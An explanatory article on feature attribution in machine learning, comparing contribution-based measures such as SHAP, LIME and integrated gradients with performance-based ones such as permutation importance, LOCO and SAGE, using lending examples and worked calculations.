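# Feature attribution measures and what they reveal about trained supervised models

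## What does it mean for an input feature to matter to a model?

A feature attribution measure scores how much each input matters to a trained predictive model. These scores are useful for models that people can't interpret directly. The coefficients of a linear regression show what each input does, but a neural network has no comparable list of numbers, and neither does a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) cites uses of attribution ranging from models of critical illness built on health records to models of behaviour built on smartphone data.

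A learning algorithm fits a supervised model to past cases with known outcomes. A lender, for example, might have records of several thousand former borrowers, each listing the borrower's income, debt, age and years in their current job, and whether they repaid or defaulted. The first four are the features, and whether the borrower defaulted is the outcome. The algorithm uses these records to build the model, a function that turns a new applicant's features into a predicted probability of default.

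A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Under squared error, a common choice, a predicted default probability of 0.2 gives a loss of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 for a borrower who defaults (an outcome of 1) and 0.2² = 0.04 for one who repays (an outcome of 0). The model's loss is the average over many borrowers. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, which makes its loss on those data too low an estimate of its loss on new borrowers. The lender therefore keeps some records out of training and measures the loss on those. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, a random forest had a low error on its training data and a much higher one on new data. The curves showing how its predictions varied with each feature were correspondingly noisy, so reading them as facts about the world would have meant mistaking some of that noise for real relationships.

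### Four questions in one word

Suppose the lender asks whether age matters. The question has several meanings, and Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate them by asking what it would take for a feature to be irrelevant. For attribution measures, four questions need keeping apart:

- Does the feature move the predictions? If not, the model returns the same output whatever the feature's value, so long as the other features stay put.
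- Does it reduce the errors? If not, the best model without the feature has as low an average loss as the best model with it.
- Is it associated with the outcome in the data? If not, borrowers with different values of the feature default at the same rate. A stricter version compares only borrowers who are alike in every other feature.
- Would changing it change the outcome? If not, an intervention that sets the feature to a new value leaves the chance of default where it was.

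A feature's usefulness for prediction can differ from its causal effect on the outcome. Suppose job loss leads to default only by reducing income, and the data include income. Among borrowers with equal incomes, employment status then adds no information about default, so a good model can ignore it even though job loss causes defaults. Conversely, the number of calls from debt collectors may predict default very well, though blocking the calls would not help borrowers repay. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which only two of five features caused the outcome. A linear model fitted to the data explained 94% of the variation in the outcome but gave all five features coefficients of nearly the same size.

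A feature can also be useful for prediction without being associated with the outcome on its own. One of the counterexamples from Raskutti and colleagues is equivalent to tossing two fair coins and recording whether they differ. Neither coin alone is associated with the result, but the two together determine it, so a model needs both. Another counterexample shows that whether a feature "reduces the errors" depends on the class of models. In it, the outcome is the square of a feature. A linear model cannot square its inputs, so adding a column of the squares reduces its loss to zero, even though the original feature already determines that column. A model flexible enough to square the feature itself would gain nothing from the column.

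These distinctions matter legally and morally in lending, because people want attributes like age to be irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues match several standard definitions of fairness to different senses of irrelevance. Demographic parity requires that predictions have no statistical association with age. Individual fairness, as they formalise it, requires that a prediction not change with age when everything else stays the same. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on age not change the predictions, even through its effects on other features. A model that doesn't take age as an input automatically satisfies individual fairness, but it can still violate demographic parity by using features such as years in the current job, which tend to rise with age.

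### Contribution and performance

Contribution-based measures score how far a feature moves the model's output. They don't use the true outcomes, so a lender can compute them for applicants whose loans still have years to run. Performance-based measures score how much a feature affects the model's errors, using a loss or accuracy metric, so the lender needs to know who defaulted to compute them.

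A feature's effect on a prediction is different from its effect on the model's performance. Suppose a model predicts a default probability of 0.4 for an applicant with heavy debts, and 0.2 for the same applicant when debt is removed from consideration. Debt contributes +0.2 to the prediction whether or not the applicant defaults. If the applicant defaults, including debt lowers the squared error by 0.28, from 0.64 to 0.36. If the applicant repays, it raises the squared error by 0.12, from 0.04 to 0.16. Over many such applicants, debt improves the model's performance only if more than 30% of them default.

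In an extreme example, Molnar and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, on 20 features of noise and an outcome unrelated to any of them. With little training data, the algorithm still found patterns. SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features, showed that the model relied on several of these features. Permutation importance, the rise in loss after shuffling a feature's column, was about zero for all of them on held-out data. Both results are correct, because the model used the features but they didn't improve its predictions on new data.

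Attribution measures also disagree in real studies, though less sharply. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues ran online games in which players decide how much to pay into a common fund, and varied 14 rules of the game. They trained a model to predict how well groups do when players can fine one another. Shuffling the feature that records whether players could chat raised the model's error on new experiments by 60%, more than three times the rise for the next feature. Shuffling the return that each player gets per coin in the fund hardly affected accuracy, even though its SHAP values had a consistent direction, with higher returns pushing predicted earnings up. A reader who saw only the SHAP plot might have built a theory around this feature. However, the error figures come from 20 new game designs,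 which is not many for ranking 14 features.

Neither kind of measure directly addresses association or causation, but Raskutti and colleagues prove conditions that link them. If a feature brings no gain in performance, it has no association with the outcome once the other features are known, provided that the class of models is rich enough to contain the true relationship and that the loss evaluates the whole predicted distribution. Squared error doesn't meet the second condition because it evaluates only the predicted average. If a feature's values are assigned at random, it has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it. Ordinary records lack this randomisation, as with applicants' incomes in lending data, so a causal reading of either kind of score needs assumptions from outside the model.

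Authors use different terms for these measures, which confuses people who read across the literature. Molnar and colleagues call SHAP a measure of feature "effects" and reserve "importance" for performance. But they also count a feature's share of the variance in the predictions as importance, and that share can be computed without outcomes and is contribution-based in the sense used here.

### One prediction or the whole model

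A local score concerns a single prediction, such as why one applicant received 0.4 when the average applicant receives 0.15. A global score describes the model across a population of borrowers. Both contribution-based and performance-based measures can be local or global, although the best-known contribution-based measure, SHAP, is local and the best-known performance-based measure, permutation importance, is global. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over many applicants gives a global contribution score (without the absolute values, positive and negative contributions would cancel). *AICO* (2025), which presents a significance test for features, computes a local performance score for each case, namely the feature's effect on accuracy, and takes the median of these scores as the global score.

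*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) links the two levels exactly. SAGE, a global measure, divides a model's reduction in loss among its features. A feature's SAGE value is the average of its local scores, which are found by dividing the loss on each single case in the same way. The debt example above likewise averages an improvement of 0.28 for each defaulter and a deterioration of 0.12 for each repayer over all the borrowers. A feature can therefore have a good global score while making predictions worse for a sizeable minority of cases.

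### With the feature and without it

Most attribution measures compare a model's behaviour with a feature to its behaviour without it. Covert and colleagues found 26 published methods that work this way and showed that three choices define each one: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure (a prediction or a loss, for one case or many), and how to summarize the results as a score. The score can be the change from removing a single feature or, as in SHAP, an average of the change over many combinations of other features.

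Removing a feature is difficult because most models cannot run with an input missing. A lender's model that expects four numbers, for example, cannot run on three. Each method therefore needs a rule for simulating absence, and most methods use one of four kinds. The examples remove income from the assessment of one applicant.

| Kind of removal | What replaces the feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
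| Fixed baseline value | One value chosen beforehand | Enter the average income of all borrowers |
| Marginal draw | Values drawn without regard to the other features | Enter the incomes of randomly picked borrowers and average the predictions |
| Conditional draw | Values drawn to fit the other features | Do the same, but pick only borrowers with similar age, debt and job tenure |
| Retraining | Nothing | Delete the income column and fit a new model |

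Each rule has a drawback. Someone has to choose the baseline, and may choose badly. An income of zero, for example, describes a destitute applicant, not one whose income is unknown. Marginal draws can pair values that never occur together. Conditional draws avoid this but require estimating how the features depend on one another, which is difficult when there are many. In some simple settings, the rules agree. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a linear model a marginal draw gives the same result as a baseline set at the average, and that marginal and conditional draws agree whenever the features are independent. These results rarely apply to lending, because borrowers' incomes, debts and ages are related and few lenders' models are linear.

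Unlike the other rules, retraining compares two separate models. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for performance-based measures, distinguishes three things that a score may describe: one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the real-world process that generated the data. An auditor who wants to know what the lender's current model does with income has to keep that model fixed. Someone deciding whether to keep collecting income data should retrain without it, because the new model may recover most of the lost accuracy from the remaining features.

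Some methods use gradients instead of removal. A gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes as a feature moves by a tiny amount. These methods also require choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys local measures of both sorts and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It recommends that anyone who publishes scores also publish the assumptions behind them, which seems reasonable because the removal rule alone can change the scores considerably.

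### From shuffled votes to SHAP

The shuffling idea dates from 2001, when Breiman, in *Random Forests*, trained a forest to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by their votes on 16 issues. Scrambling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest trained on that issue alone did about as well as one trained on all 16. Breiman called the approach "only a beginning". In the same year, judging from Covert and colleagues' account, Lipovetsky and Conklin used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff, to divide the accuracy of a linear regression among its inputs. Strobl and colleagues proposed a conditional version of shuffling in 2008. A year later Štrumbelj and colleagues applied the Shapley value to individual predictions, which required training a separate model for every subset of the features. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko dropped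 the retraining and filled in absent features with random values. Two more local methods followed in 2016: LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and Quantitative Input Influence, another Shapley method. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and showed that both of these, along with several techniques specific to neural networks, were closely related to it.

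## How do contribution-based measures divide a prediction among features?

SHAP takes its rule from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley about players who cooperate for a joint payoff. Any group of players, called a coalition, has a worth v(S), the payoff that its members S could earn without the rest. Suppose the players join one at a time in random order, and each receives the rise in worth at the moment of joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of these receipts over all possible orders. For player i in a game of d players, the formula is

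φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't include i, where |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of the d! orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the rise in worth when i joins S.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey state for games whose empty coalition is worth nothing:

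- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of all of them together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the two.

In SHAP, the players are the features of one case, and v(S) is the model's prediction with the features in S at their actual values and the others removed. The worth of the empty coalition is the prediction with every feature removed, which is usually not zero. The SHAP values divide the difference between that prediction and the actual one among the features. The analyst still has to choose how to remove features. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package, calls the results marginal Shapley values if the removed features' values are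 drawn from their marginal distribution, and conditional Shapley values if they are drawn from their distribution given the features in S.

### A worked example

The model f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, where a and b are each 0 or 1, predicts 22 when a = b = 1. The table gives the worth of each coalition under two removal rules. One sets a removed feature to 0, and the other replaces it with a fair coin toss and averages the predictions.

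| Features known | Removed features set to 0 | Removed features tossed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 14.5 |
| a only | 14 | 18 |
| b only | 12 | 17 |
| Both | 22 | 22 |

With the baseline (0,0), a and b can join in two orders. If a joins first, it raises the prediction from 10 to 14, and b then raises it to 22. If b joins first, it raises the prediction from 10 to 12, and a then raises it to 22. So a adds 4 or 10, which averages 7, and b adds 8 or 2, which averages 5. The two scores sum to 12, the total increase from 10 to 22.

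The axioms give the same answer without averaging over orders. The game is the sum of three simpler games, worth 4 when a is present, 2 when b is present, and 6 only when both are present. The dummy and efficiency axioms give a all of the 4 and b all of the 2. Symmetry splits the 6 equally, and additivity gives totals of 4 + 3 = 7 for a and 2 + 3 = 5 for b. Shapley's uniqueness proof generalises this argument, because every game is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing games.

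Now let a and b be independent fair coins. The average prediction is 10 + 4(½) + 2(½) + 6(¼) = 14.5 when neither is known, 18 when only a = 1 is known, and 17 when only b = 1 is known. So a adds 3.5 if it is revealed first and 22 − 17 = 5 if it is revealed second, and its score is the average, 4.25. For b, the figures are 2.5 and 4, and the score is 3.25. The two scores sum to 7.5, the difference between 14.5 and 22.

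The two scores differ only because they compare the same case with different baselines. The score of 7 is a's share of the rise from a case that has neither feature. The score of 4.25 is its share of the rise above the average prediction, and half the cases in that average already have a = 1. With a baseline of (1,0), a would score 0, since the case and the baseline have the same value of a, and b would get the whole difference of 8. A lender could compare a rejected applicant with the average applicant or with a typical approved one, and get different scores for the same rejection.

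None of these numbers measures the effect of changing a. If a fell to 0, the prediction would drop by 10, from 22 to 12, because it would lose both the interaction and the 4 that a adds on its own. A reader who used 4.25 to predict that drop would underestimate it by more than half.

The scores are easier to read for a linear model. With marginal draws, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. But an applicant with exactly average income gets an income score of zero however large the coefficient. A zero score for one applicant is therefore no evidence that the model ignores income.

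*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proposed SHAP interaction values to separate joint effects from individual ones. For the baseline (0,0), these values would be 4 for a, 2 for b and 6 for the pair, stored as two entries of 3. Adding each feature's own entry to its half of the interaction gives back 7 and 5.

### Scores for the whole model

The usual global summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, which *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes as the average size of a feature's contribution across the input distribution. For the coin-toss version of the example, there are four equally likely cases:

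| a, b | Prediction | SHAP value of a | SHAP value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 22 | +4.25 | +3.25 |
| 1, 0 | 14 | +2.75 | −3.25 |
| 0, 1 | 12 | −4.25 | +1.75 |
| 0, 0 | 10 | −2.75 | −1.75 |

The mean absolute SHAP values for f are 3.5 for a and 2.5 for b. The model g = 8.5 + 7a + 5b, which has no interaction, gives the same two values, so a bar chart of them would be identical for both models. Yet switching a on always adds 7 in g, whereas in f it adds 4 or 10 depending on b.

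Absolute values also hide direction, so a feature that raises every prediction it touches can have the same bar as one that raises half and lowers half. Averaging hides whether a feature has a large effect on a few predictions or a small effect on many. A feature that shifts one prediction in a hundred by 10 points has the same mean as one that shifts every prediction by 0.1 points. In medicine the first kind may be more worrying, and Lundberg and colleagues combined the individual values of thousands of people partly to find risk factors for death that are rare but have large effects.

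Variance-based scores measure how much of the variance in the predictions comes from each feature. The predictions of f have a variance of 20.75. The average prediction is 18 or 11, depending on a, and each is 3.5 from the overall mean, so a alone accounts for 3.5² = 12.25 of the variance. Similarly, b alone accounts for 2.5² = 6.25, and the remaining 2.25 comes from their interaction.

The first-order Sobol index of a feature is the share of variance it accounts for alone, here 59% for a and 30% for b. The total Sobol index also includes every interaction that the feature takes part in, which gives 70% and 41%. The first-order indices sum to less than 100% because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices sum to more than 100% because they count it twice. Shapley effects always sum to 100%. They apply Shapley's rule, with the worth of a coalition defined as the variance it explains.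 This splits the interaction equally between a and b, giving 64% and 36%.

Feature a's share would be 58% if measured by mean absolute SHAP value. The variance-based share is higher because squaring gives more weight to large effects. The gap between a first-order and a total index is also an easy way to spot interactions. The gap is zero for g and 11 percentage points for f, a difference that the mean absolute values do not show.

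### What the computation costs

The exact formula requires the worth of all 2ᵈ coalitions. With 20 features, that is over a million coalitions for each applicant, and each worth may be an average over many predictions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

The simplest way to avoid going through every order is to sample. The program draws random orders, adds the features one at a time in each order, and averages the change in the prediction when each feature is added. The estimate is right on average, but its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

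KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. It represents each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, for features present and absent, and fits a linear equation that predicts the coalition's worth from its row. Each feature's coefficient is its score. A coalition of s features gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where d is the total number of features and C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. With four features, a coalition of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a coalition of two gets 0.125. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, so the equation must match their worth exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all coalitions returns the exact Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of coalitions, so its scores vary somewhat from run to run.

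TreeSHAP, from *Explainable AI for Trees*, computes exact SHAP values, but only for models built from decision trees. A single tree has at most one distinct output per leaf, and the algorithm tracks which coalitions lead to which leaf as it moves down the tree. The model adds or averages its trees' outputs, so by additivity TreeSHAP can add or average their SHAP values. Its running time grows with T × L × D², for T trees with L leaves each and a depth of D. For a thousand trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps.

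Lundberg and colleagues estimated how much computing time this saves on a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ coalitions, too many to enumerate. Sampling-based methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for reliable SHAP values and more than three years for interaction values.

TreeSHAP's values are exact only for a given removal rule. By default, it estimates the effect of absent features from how the training cases divided at each branch. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, found that this method gives heavily biased estimates of conditional Shapley values when features are dependent.

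They also found a fault in how analysts score categorical features. Software often splits a feature such as the purpose of a loan into several yes-or-no columns, and analysts then add up the columns' SHAP values to get a score for purpose. But splitting one player into several changes the game, so the sum generally differs from the score the undivided feature would get. In one simulation, the sum often had the wrong sign, and the other features' scores changed too. The remedy is to treat all of a feature's columns as one player, so that they join and leave together.

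### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple equation to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The equation's coefficients are the features' scores. KernelSHAP uses the same method, but with the weights that produce Shapley values. In LIME, the user chooses how to alter and weight the copies, so the scores need not add up to the difference between the prediction and any reference value.

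Integrated gradients suits neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the input. It moves all the features together in a straight line from a baseline to the actual case, and adds up each feature's effect on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here x is the case, x′ the baseline, and t the fraction of the distance covered. In the example, along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), the gradient for a, 4 + 6b, averages 7, and the gradient for b, 2 + 6a, averages 5. These match the SHAP values for the baseline (0,0), but the two methods don't always agree. For f = a²b, integrated gradients attributes two thirds of the prediction at (1,1) to a, because the output is more sensitive to a along the line, whereas SHAP splits the prediction equally. Both methods satisfy efficiency. Integrated gradients doesn't work for a decision tree, because the tree's output is flat almost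 everywhere and so has a gradient of zero.

### Can an irrelevant feature outscore a relevant one?

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have argued since 2023 that SHAP values can mislead even when computed exactly. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use logic to define which features are relevant to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing their values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They argue that if SHAP measures importance, a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

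Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a very small counterexample, a tree with two yes-or-no features:

- If x₁ = 1, the tree predicts 1, whatever x₂ is.
- If x₁ = 0, it predicts −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1.

When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the model predicts 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this prediction, and the prediction can't change unless x₁ does, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The SHAP values here assume that all four inputs are equally likely. The average prediction is then 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only x₁ known, 1.25 with only x₂ known, and 1 with both known. x₁ adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and −0.25 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0. x₂ adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and 0 if it is revealed second, so its SHAP value is 0.25 even though it is irrelevant.

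Knowing x₁ raises the prediction to 1 in one order and lowers it to 1 in the other, and the two changes cancel. The score of x₂ comes entirely from cases with x₁ = 0, even though x₁ is not 0 here. In *Explainability is Not a Game*, the revised version of their article for *Communications of the ACM*, Marques-Silva and Huang present a similar tree as a college's forecast of how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. The tree always forecasts one activity for honours students, yet for one such student, honours status scores 0, while her field of study and her urban home have nonzero scores. In a second tree, which differs only in the forecasts for arts students outside the honours programme, honours status ranks first.

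Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the highest score of all for at least one input. Counted by input instead of by function, the rates are about 10% and 0.16%. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that such functions exist for any number of features.

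In SHAP's defense, it is meant to account for the gap between 0.75 and 1, and learning that x₂ = 1 does raise the expected prediction for someone who doesn't yet know x₁. The example also doesn't violate the dummy axiom, which covers only features that add nothing to any coalition. But Marques-Silva and Huang point out that early advocates of the method went further, promising that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get zero. Their *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that some of the counterexamples don't depend on their definition of an explanation, because it is clear from the function itself which features matter.

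The SHAP values in the example correctly account for the prediction's departure from the average. But a rejected applicant who asks which facts settled the decision is asking about relevance, and she can get the wrong answer from SHAP values.

Many of the examples are also designed to produce misleading scores. *The Explanation Game* (2025) includes a four-feature tree whose leaf values are set so that the two influential features score exactly 0. Trees grown from data are not designed this way, although Huang and Marques-Silva report finding irrelevant features with misleading scores in practical decision trees too. The Mindful Modeler blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence. It accepts criticisms of SHAP mostly as guidance for research and argues for using imperfect methods in the meantime. That argument is reasonable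 for exploring a model, where a misleading score wastes some time, but weaker when the score is the reason given to a person for a decision.

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the worth assigned to each coalition of features, which they identify as the source of SHAP's problem. In their version, a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In their tree, the coalitions that contain x₁ are then worth 1 and the others 0, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. They prove that a feature's corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

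The correction has drawbacks. Computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, even for some logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute. The scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. They also need a rule for when two predictions count as the same. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses exact equality for the small tree and allows a tolerance for models with numerical outputs. A lender would need a tolerance, because if a default probability of 0.401 counted as different from 0.400, almost every feature the model uses would be relevant to almost every applicant.

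A version that needs less computation keeps the SHAP software but replaces the model with an indicator of whether the prediction stays the same. The 2024 paper tests it on six small trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the modified version did so for none. This result is encouraging but limited, because the trees came from the group's own earlier counterexamples and the modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid the same fault.

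### What the axioms settle

Once the worth of every coalition is fixed, the axioms allow only one way to divide the prediction, which is an advantage over improvised rules. An older method for trees, which Lundberg and colleagues call Saabas values, follows the case down its branch and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. Suppose a tree predicts 1 if a and b are both 1 and otherwise 0, and it splits on a first. If a and b are independent fair coin flips and both come up 1, the average goes from 0.25 to 0.5 at the first split and to 1 at the second. So a gets 0.25 and b gets 0.5, although they affect the prediction in the same way. SHAP gives each of them 0.375. A feature's Saabas value can even fall when someone changes the model to rely more on that feature. SHAP values have a property that prevents this, which Lundberg and Lee call consistency.

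The axioms don't determine the value of a coalition, which is the subject of most of the disputes above. The scores of 7 and 4.25 for feature a both satisfy all four axioms, as do the original and corrected scores for the two-feature tree. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't show whether the model is good.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They proved that, for smooth models and under a continuity condition, every method satisfying efficiency, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom gives nearly the same result as multiplying each feature's gradient by its distance from the baseline, with a possible discrepancy that grows with the model's curvature. They object that the axioms therefore keep all these methods close to a crude one with known faults. But the theorem constrains the methods tightly only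 when the model is close to linear, which is where people least need help. For a strongly curved model, two methods can satisfy the same axioms and still disagree widely.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop efficiency. One of their resulting measures gives each feature the average prediction with that feature held at its actual value. In the worked example, this gives 18 for a and 17 for b, which are easy to interpret individually but don't add up to the prediction of 22.

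The axioms also don't guarantee that scores are stable. In a model without interactions, a feature's SHAP value under marginal draws is the height of that feature's curve above its average. If the curve for income is jagged, two applicants with slightly different incomes may get income scores of opposite sign, and neither can tell this from their own explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, argue that SHAP values alone therefore carry no information about how a sufficiently complex model behaves. They propose that providers attach a card to each explanation, with evidence of how stable the scores are and plain instructions on which conclusions the scores support. They add that even the card can't connect the scores to the prediction when the model has strong interactions.

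## How do performance-based measures work out what a feature adds to accuracy?

Performance-based measures all compare a model's loss when a feature is available with its loss when the feature is removed. They differ in how they remove the feature and in how they divide credit for gains that several features produce together.

One example is the model f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, where a and b are independent fair coins. Suppose each outcome equals f plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The average squared error of f is then 4, and no model could do better.

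### Permutation importance

Permutation importance (PFI) takes four steps:

1. Compute the trained model's loss on a set of cases with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each case gets a value from a randomly chosen case. Leave the other columns and the outcomes alone.
3. Compute the loss again with the same model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, average the new losses, and subtract the original loss.

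Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write the score as

PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

L is the loss, Y is the outcome, and E is the average over cases. X₋ⱼ is all the features except j, and X̃ⱼ is a value of feature j drawn independently of the other features and the outcome.

In the example, shuffling a gives half the cases the wrong value. Their predictions then move by 4 if b = 0 and by 10 if b = 1, which adds 16 or 100 to the squared error, an average of 58. Only half the cases are affected, so the loss rises by 29, from 4 to 33. Shuffling b raises it by 17, to 21.

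Some analysts divide the two losses instead of subtracting them, which gives 8.25 for a and 5.25 for b. A ratio may be easier to compare across models, but *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl, 2018) points out that the ratio becomes unstable when the original loss is close to zero. The ratio also depends heavily on noise that no feature can explain. If the noise had a variance of 100, the difference for a would still be 29, but the ratio would fall to 1.29.

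Breiman's original version worked only for random forests. Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the cases. Breiman measured each tree's loss on the cases left out of its sample, before and after shuffling, and averaged the differences over the trees. In 2018 Fisher, Rudin and Dominici extended the method to any model, since the four steps need only predictions from the model. They also showed how to remove the randomness of shuffling by giving each case the feature's value from every other case in turn. With 1,000 cases, that takes 999,000 predictions per feature, compared with 10,000 for ten shuffles.

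PFI scores don't sum to a meaningful total when features interact. Shuffling both columns in the example raises the loss by 41.5, but the separate scores sum to 46 because each includes the whole loss from breaking the interaction. Casalicchio and colleagues simulated an outcome with three equally strong features and an equally strong interaction between two of them. For models able to learn the interaction, each interacting feature had about twice the PFI of the third feature. Under a Shapley rule, which splits the interaction between the two features, each was about 1.5 times as important as the third.

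### Redrawing and retraining

Conditional importance (CFI) uses the same formula as PFI, but X̃ⱼ comes from the distribution of feature j given the other features:

CFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))], with X̃ⱼ ~ P(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ)

The loss therefore rises only to the extent that the feature carries information that the other features don't. In the worked example, a and b are independent, so CFI equals PFI.

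Burk and colleagues' software offers several methods of drawing the replacement values. One assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. It is fast but works only for numerical features. Two others use decision trees to learn the distribution and can handle a mix of numerical and categorical features, though the more flexible of the two takes more computing time. If the chosen method approximates the distribution badly, the CFI score will be wrong even though the model and the outcomes are the same.

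An analyst can also condition on only some of the other features, which gives a measure called relative feature importance. A doctor might use it to find out whether a few cheap blood tests already provide the information that an expensive one would add.

LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out", removes the feature from the data altogether. The analyst trains a second model without it, using the same algorithm and settings, and compares the two models' losses on the same cases:

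LOCOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here f₋ⱼ is the model trained without feature j. Without a, the best model in the example predicts 12 when b = 0, halfway between 10 and 14, and 17 when b = 1, halfway between 12 and 22. Leaving out a therefore shifts the predictions by 2 when b = 0 and by 5 when b = 1. This adds an average of 14.5 to the squared error, which is the LOCO score of a. The same calculation gives b a score of 8.5.

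Both scores are exactly half the PFI scores, although the features are independent and the original model is as good as possible. After shuffling, f still responds to a at full strength, even when the value is wrong. The retrained model gets no value of a, so it predicts the middle of the possible outcomes and makes smaller errors.

PFI and CFI evaluate one trained model, whereas LOCO compares two. Retraining adds noise because many algorithms start from random settings and produce slightly different models from the same data. Burk and colleagues recommend retraining several times in such cases, since a small LOCO score may otherwise reflect chance differences between training runs.

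### Dividing the performance among the features

SAGE and XPER both apply Shapley's rule to performance, so the worth of a coalition of features depends on how well the model predicts with only those features. Neither method retrains the model, but they treat the absent features differently.

SAGE averages the model's predictions over the possible values of the absent features, and then computes the loss of that average prediction. If f_S(X_S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ the average when none are, the worth of S is

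v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]

XPER reverses the order by computing the performance metric separately for each possible value of the absent features and then averaging the results. Hué, Hurlin and colleagues (2022), who introduced XPER in *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance*, draw these values independently of the known features and the outcome. SAGE has one version that draws values independently of the known features and another that draws them conditional on those features.

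Suppose a = 1, b is unknown and the outcome is 22. The model predicts 14 if b = 0 and 22 if b = 1. SAGE uses the average prediction, 18, which has a squared error of 16. XPER averages the squared errors of 14 and 22, which are 64 and 0, and gets 32. Under squared error, XPER's figure always exceeds SAGE's by the variance of the predictions being averaged, here 16. Over all cases, the losses are:

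| Features known | Loss of the average prediction (SAGE) | Average of the losses (XPER) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.75 | 45.5 |
| a only | 12.5 | 21 |
| b only | 18.5 | 33 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

In SAGE, feature a lowers the loss by 12.25 if it is added first and by 14.5 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 13.375. Feature b scores 7.375, and the two scores sum to 20.75, the model's total improvement over a constant prediction. In XPER, the corresponding reductions for a are 24.5 and 29, so a scores 26.75, and b scores 14.75. XPER's scores are twice as large as SAGE's, but a gets 64% of the total under both measures.

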